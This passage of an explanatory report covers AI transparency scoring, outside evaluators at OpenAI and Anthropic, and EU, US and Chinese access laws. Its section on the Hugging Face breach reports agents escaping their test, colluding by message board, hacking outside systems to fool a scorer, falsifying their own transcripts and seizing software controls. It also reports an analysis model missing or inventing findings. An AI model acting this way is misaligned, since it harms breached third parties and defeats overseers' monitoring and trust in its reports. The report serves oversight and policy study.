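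IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends heavily on a company's choices. But IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a frontier model has more to lose if its disclosures help rivals.

The index also shows that outsiders can do little to check the safety and performance results that companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of their models' abilities, but none disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell a capable model from one that had already seen the answers. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM released the code and prompts others would need to repeat its risk tests.

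Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let people download their flagship models, but all three scored in the bottom half. An auditor can have full white-box access to one of these models and still know almost nothing about its training data.

### Whether a disclosure score means anything

When the first edition of the index came out, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI published a long attack on it, arguing mainly that it measures how well a company documents a commercial product. GPT-4 had received 48 points even though OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it made the model, while releasing both the weights and the training data was worth about three. A company could therefore raise its score by hiring people to write documents. The critics compared this to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries,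 which may be good practice but doesn't make the company more transparent. The critics had a stake in the scores, because they or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model that they thought the index had marked unfairly.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) had anticipated much of this in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They warned that readers would mistake a score for a measure of responsibility and that companies might game the index, and they advised using it alongside other measures. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) repeats their statement that transparency is "not a panacea" and that it helps if outside experts, independent auditors and affected communities are involved. EleutherAI had already rejected such warnings as a defense, arguing that listing the dangers of a scorecard does not excuse publishing one that has them.

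The 2025 edition addresses part of the objection. A company must now list the abilities it specifically trained for, and no longer gets a point for saying that its language model can generate text. To get credit for a reproducible test, it must publish the code and prompts so others can run the test and check the reported result.

Most of the other points still depend on the company's word. The scorers check that a statement exists and is specific enough, but they cannot compare IBM's $10 million with IBM's accounts. A company that reports a dangerous flaw can also outscore one that has a safe model but says little about it. The index is therefore most useful as a list of claims for auditors to check and of subjects on which a company has made no claim.

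## Outside evaluators at work inside AI companies

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators work in their offices and read internal records. In their reports, the evaluators describe what the companies let them examine, what they found, and what the companies would not let them publish.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The AI agents in the test should have had no contact with the internet or with one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 20, a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI linked it to its agents, and the company announced this the next day.

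OpenAI then agreed to let three outsiders study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no fee but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, of which the team used about $400,000 worth.

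OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The people who wrote the test estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the permitted way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

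The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset.

The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that powered about 5% of the agents, but not the unreleased research model that powered nearly all the others. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could only read what the model had done, not test what it would do in other circumstances.

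OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. They also marked where OpenAI had removed details, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which readers would need to know to understand why the model behaved as it did.

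### How the investigators found a gap in their evidence

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more, and got another 200 or so. The full set of messages arrived late on the last day.

On their second visit, the investigators checked whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random, found 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had selected every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the message board.

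In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced each one and concluded that another six came from agents in their set. If those six attributions are right, only one message was left unattributed, which gives 95% confidence that the set includes the agents behind at least 95% of the messages. Because some transcripts had gaps or ended early, the investigators gave a lower estimate, a little over 90%, for their coverage of the agents' activity on the board.

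The additional transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only during the third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reported that Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" during that visit. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its conclusions would have relied on less than a third of the relevant activity.

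The investigators could measure the gap because they had two records to compare. They had no such check on events outside the agreed dates. A case report like this is good evidence of what a company showed outsiders and what they found in it, but not of what was in records the company never offered. Even within the agreed dates, the investigators sometimes had to rely on OpenAI's own claims. For example, OpenAI estimated that the main message board held at least 95% of the messages agents had passed through the same software. METR found this estimate consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate it carefully.

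The three investigators also had far too much material to read. A single transcript often ran to millions of tokens, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

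METR noticed no specific lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. It argues that it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI help. Using a rival's model would have avoided the conflict of interest but might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to the rival. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines could have avoided both problems, but it might have been worse at the work.

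### Two reports on the same incident

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

The two reports emphasize different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks and had inferred that the site might host relevant models, datasets and solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records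 for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are right, hiding a test's answers better would not remove the main reason for the attack.

The investigators also found that agents often recognized they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

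OpenAI's report covers much of what the investigators could not examine, including OpenAI's own mistakes. Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, during training. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking the same test and using a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test.

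On July 5, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software they were using to communicate. OpenAI took that software offline and blocked the routes the agents had used, then resumed security tests on July 7. The next day, agents set up a new message board. OpenAI acknowledged that the incident-response leaders had not recognized the significance of the earlier messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) called this a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

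After the break-in at Hugging Face, agents then compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. On July 19, an alert about that activity finally led staff to the connection with Hugging Face. The investigators' date range excluded these events and everything before June 26. The June 27 alert fell within that range, but the agreement ruled out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. It also excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

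The investigators could therefore judge the agents' conduct but not the company's. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped validate key findings. But CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so it was not in the same position as an investigator who can publish a separate account. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting the missed warnings, which outsiders might never have learned about otherwise. Still, no independent published report has examined whether staff should have stopped the tests in June.

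### METR's critics and its dependence on access

Jackson and Ford praised OpenAI for inviting respected researchers but thought the arrangement was inadequate. They objected that three people had only six days, had to rely on one of the models involved, and got the fuller data late. Their main objection was that a company with a financial interest in the outcome had chosen the investigators and decided what they could see.

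METR defends the arrangement as a strong precedent. OpenAI invited the team back twice, supplied more data on request and let it run its analysis faster, while OpenAI's own staff were still working out what had happened. But Cotra agreed with the critics' main point, writing that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily.

METR needs good relations with AI companies to do its work, and it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident. In a footnote to the report, the investigators acknowledged that these considerations had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

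Refusing fees doesn't remove this kind of pressure. METR can afford to turn down companies' money because donors committed about $71 million in six months, according to its August 2026 funding update. But METR still needs permission to enter a company's offices. Investigators could stop worrying about being invited back only if they had a right of access that the company couldn't withdraw.

METR has still published harsh judgments. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR (2026) found that a survey about how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months later, so at least one company has tolerated serious criticism.

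### Who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quoted two anonymous people familiar with the talks, who said both companies privately sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

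The companies feared that outside evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. Negotiators discussed having staff watch the evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators from working inside two AI companies at once. Having staff watch could discourage employees from speaking frankly, especially if the observers reported to the managers whose decisions the evaluators were assessing. Barring evaluators from working at two companies is a normal precaution against leaks, although there may not be enough qualified evaluators for each company to have its own.

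According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators publish as late as October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and what they publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from firms new to the work while they learn how its models operate. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

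These replies leave Anthropic with the most control over newcomers. It may have good reason to check their work for technical mistakes, but it could do that by sending comments or publishing a reply, without needing the power to withhold approval.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work, and that it said when announcing the appointment that pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, published in October, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. One contract is unlikely to make a firm as large as Accenture dependent on Anthropic, but Accenture's leaders may still want to keep Anthropic as a client.

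On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out that it could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

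### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's first report after the announcement showed how much the power to redact matters. METR had been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between August 12 and October 29, it had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing, test results and AI use. As at OpenAI, METR accepted no payment except free use of the company's models.

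METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists important evidence that METR could discuss and important evidence that it could not.

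The benchmark scores are the only part of the case that readers can examine for themselves. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. For the rest of the case, readers must trust METR's judgment of data they can't see. Both companies' promises of editorial freedom cover findings, and a company can keep such a promise while removing the evidence behind those findings. One of Reuters' sources had warned that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risks.

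The access was still valuable, because METR could compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, described the private version as less certain. In it, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

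The wording mattered because Anthropic had an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Readers of only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

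No common standard governs these arrangements, and each evaluator negotiates its own terms with each company. Experts told Reuters that without standards or legislation, companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. METR's team now has the most extensive access that Anthropic has publicly described. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training, which could reveal problems earlier than testing just before release.

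### Access before release

Evaluators who test a model before its release usually get less access than METR had at Anthropic. In 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5 before publication. This requirement gave OpenAI more formal control than a right to remove confidential details would have, though METR could tell readers about it.

METR has also reviewed companies' written safety cases. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that certain Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what Anthropic was withholding from the public. It acknowledged that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR read an unredacted sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and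 found that it generally represented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

A report can also leave out a lot without redactions. The February 2026 report that METR criticized contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to assess. But it only summarized the internal tests, monitoring and staff survey that it relied on heavily. METR had seen some of this material through other work and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

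Government testers have also had good access, but not reliably. In 2025, OpenAI reported giving the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that did not refuse harmful requests, which let testers find out what a model can do if its safeguards fail. But in September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

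About two weeks later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had now declined twice in a month. The institute tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, so if a company declines, the institute may have to wait for the public release and test only what customers can use.

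## Access that laws and governments already provide

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to test anyone's model, so Anthropic could turn it away. The European Commission has such a right, and other laws make companies report to officials or pay for an outside audit. These regimes differ in whether the access covers the system that customers use and whether anyone outside government can learn the result.

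### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes software that scores people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants as "high-risk". Article 74 entitles the national authority checking such a system to see all the provider's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test it, remotely where appropriate. For a bank's scoring model, that authority is normally the financial supervisor. The authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient.

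Putting the code last does little harm, because the training data usually reveals more about a learned model. Article 74 also doesn't mention the model's parameters, which is a bigger gap. The EU's general rules on product inspections cover embedded software, and that may be enough to give inspectors access to the parameters. The Act also places duties on businesses that use high-risk systems, so a supervisor could question the bank about how it uses the score as well as the vendor about the model.

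Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, officials must protect trade secrets and source code, request only what they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. A public EU database will name each high-risk system's provider and purpose. But the Act imposes no general duty on authorities to publish inspection findings, so a rejected applicant might never learn that they had examined the model.

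No supervisor can yet enforce these requirements against a lender. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

### The Commission and general-purpose models

The amendments did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance (Article 91). If that is not enough, or if it is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). The developer must then provide access through an API or other technical means, including source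 code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests to the news site Euractiv. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies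 got questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect another, and a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office does not appear to have used its power to evaluate a model yet.

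Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI had never released the model that ran nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became real-world testing when the agents got onto the internet, although nobody at OpenAI intended that. It could also point out that some of the agents ran on a public model. If the exemption applies, EU inspectors may have no say over a company's most capable models during the months when only its own staff use them.

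Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must also report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported that attack, but not its agents' use of a German-language website as a message board or their activity in May on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers disclosed the RubyGems activity in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

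The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the company makes the first judgment about whether to tell regulators. The RubyGems case shows the weakness of that arrangement, even if OpenAI is right about what its agents did, because the AI Office had no formal report to compare with the researchers' account.

### External evaluation and the training-data summary

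Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter requires them to have qualified independent evaluators test a high-risk-tier model, one powerful enough to pose risks across the EU, before release. Developers are exempt if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for evaluators and found none. After release, they must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must also promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, which addresses one of the threats auditors face from terms of service.

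OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Under the code, the developer still chooses which evaluators to admit. It sends the AI Office a full report on the model but has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, even if the model's weights are free to download. In the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used, state whether they licensed data or used their customers' data, and list the websites they scraped. The list must cover the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by how much content the developer took from each, though small companies may list fewer.

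California's AB 2013 doesn't require a list like this. A newspaper could probably find its site on the European list, but an illustrator with a small personal website probably couldn't, because sites that contributed little content fall below the cut-off. The European template also doesn't require companies to list individual works or to describe filtering and weighting in enough detail for an auditor to reproduce them.

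Many developers have published only sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted those that had not published the form. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Audits and research under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services use algorithms to choose the posts and ads their users see. The act can also cover a chatbot that is part of such a service. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into how X had deployed Grok.

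Article 37 requires each of these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company is meeting its duties under the act, including its duty to assess and reduce the risks its algorithms create. The company must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, and answer questions. The company chooses the auditing firm, but the firm may not charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same service for more than ten years in a row, or have sold the company related services in the year before.

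The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with its response to any recommendations. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but must send the full text to the Commission and the national regulator with its reasons for each removal. This is a clear improvement on METR's arrangement with Anthropic, under which no public authority had a right to read the redacted evidence and object to the redactions.

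Article 40 gives researchers a separate way to get a platform's internal data. They apply to the national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organization, have no commercial interest in the work, can keep the data secure and need it to study a risk to the EU. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The researchers must make their results public free of charge. Detailed rules for this procedure took effect on October 29, 2025.

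The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". It must also suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. As in CK's case, the company has to persuade a public body that secrecy matters. Even a valid trade secret may lead only to tighter conditions, such as analyzing the data in a secure environment.

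Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can also ask a platform directly for data that is already public on it, without going through the regulator. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, including obstructing this access. It found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from scraping public posts and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X challenged the decision in court. The case could settle whether a platform's terms of service can override the right to collect public data, but it will not test the trade secret plea, which concerns internal data.

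The Commission can see more of a platform's internal workings than researchers can. In January 2025, it asked X for internal documents about its recommendation algorithm and for access to some of its commercial APIs. That access covers the deployed system as it handles real users' posts. The public may learn about it only from a later decision.

### What American states receive

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies on companies' own reports. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessment of its catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that every three months they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models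 internally. California therefore receives some information about unreleased models, which the EU may be unable to inspect.

SB 53 gives no California official the right to test a model or search a company's records. Reports to the state under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. A company may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must say what sort of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework, according to METR's *frontier ai regulations*.

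The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The definition of an incident, set out in a California Assembly analysis of the bill, explains why. Theft or alteration of a model, or a developer's loss of control over one, counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The attack injured nobody and presumably caused far less damage than that.

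Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. But this rule applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI had designed its test to make agents hack, not to make them deceive OpenAI, and METR's investigators found that some agents had falsified their own transcripts. Someone could therefore argue that the attack qualified, but LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether it did.

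A report would have added little in this case, because OpenAI announced the attack itself. KQED reported that Hugging Face had by then detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. The narrow definition matters more when a company stays silent and the victim doesn't know whose agents were responsible. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the attack. OpenAI, which once fought the law, has asked California to strengthen it.

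New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and gives the work to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. But LawAI points out that the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. The shorter deadline will not help with incidents outside that definition.

SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The annual audits will start in 2028. The law also sets rules on what auditors may access, how long companies must keep the results and what they must publish, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation and advised on the bill's wording, compares the auditors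 to accounting firms that check whether a company's financial records are true.

These audits may also be more limited than financial audits, because accountants have detailed standards to check a company against, while a frontier developer writes much of its own safety framework. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak. The auditor might also examine only the company's governance and never test the model that customers use. Nobody can properly judge how serious these limits are until the first audits appear.

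Two other states have focused first on auditors. California's AB 1405 creates a public register and forbids unregistered firms to offer or conduct AI audits, while SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on auditing standards. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. These measures may make auditors more competent, but they don't give them access to any company's records.

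### Federal testing that the public cannot see

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that encourages developers to give the US government access to advanced models before release. Operators of some critical infrastructure can get access too. The access period is 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

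The arrangement is formally voluntary. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), argues that the result is licensing in practice. Developers have a strong reason to volunteer if they know the government can act like this.

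The government has not published the framework for this testing. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), says the framework "must be public". The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

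There are good reasons to classify the test questions and any attack a model discovers, but those reasons don't apply to the rules of the process, such as which agency runs the tests, what a company must hand over and what happens if a model does badly. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether two companies got the same treatment. The tests also take place before release, so they may miss later changes to the model or its safeguards.

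The Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the department. But its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Because the center's tests are largely secret, outsiders would have trouble telling if anyone had altered a finding, though the request doesn't show that anyone has.

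### The White House accord and the FTC

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control: monitoring of their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors that oversees everything. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalizing self-regulation.

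The accord doesn't say who is qualified to do the external assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026) warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or leave the most serious risks out of the contract. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government or the public what the auditor found.

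The Federal Trade Commission can force companies to provide documents and testimony. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

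The FTC can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it needed no new AI law for this. It can compare what a company told customers with what its staff wrote internally, much as METR did at Anthropic. But it can investigate only possible violations of consumer protection law. Federal law also bars it from publishing trade secrets, and documents it obtains by subpoena are exempt from public records requests. Outsiders would normally see the evidence only if the FTC brought a case or announced a settlement.

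### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require developers of public chatbots that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. During an inspection, a company must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its rules for labeling data and how its algorithm works. Unlike European officials seeking source code, inspectors don't have to try other methods first, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

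China's internet regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the process. Users can check whether a chatbot is listed, but not how it performed. A listing is also weak evidence of safety, as most Western auditors use the term, because much of the assessment concerns whether a chatbot's answers comply with China's censorship rules.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who may look, and at what | Trigger | Does it reach the deployed system? | What people outside government can learn |
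|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 for lending and hiring) | National authorities: documents, datasets and, as a last resort, source code | Compliance check | Yes, including how a business uses it | A database entry; no general duty to publish findings |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission and experts it appoints: documents, then the model | Suspected breach, missing information or EU-wide risk | Yes; unreleased models are disputed | The training-data summary, and sometimes a summary of the risk report |
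| Digital Services Act, audits | A paid independent auditor: all relevant data and premises | Every year | Yes | The audit report, with confidential parts removed |
| Digital Services Act, research | Approved researchers: internal data the regulator requests for them | Approved application | Yes, through its data | The published research |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | State officials: what the company reports | Publication duties, and incidents that meet a narrow definition | Only through the company's account | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions |
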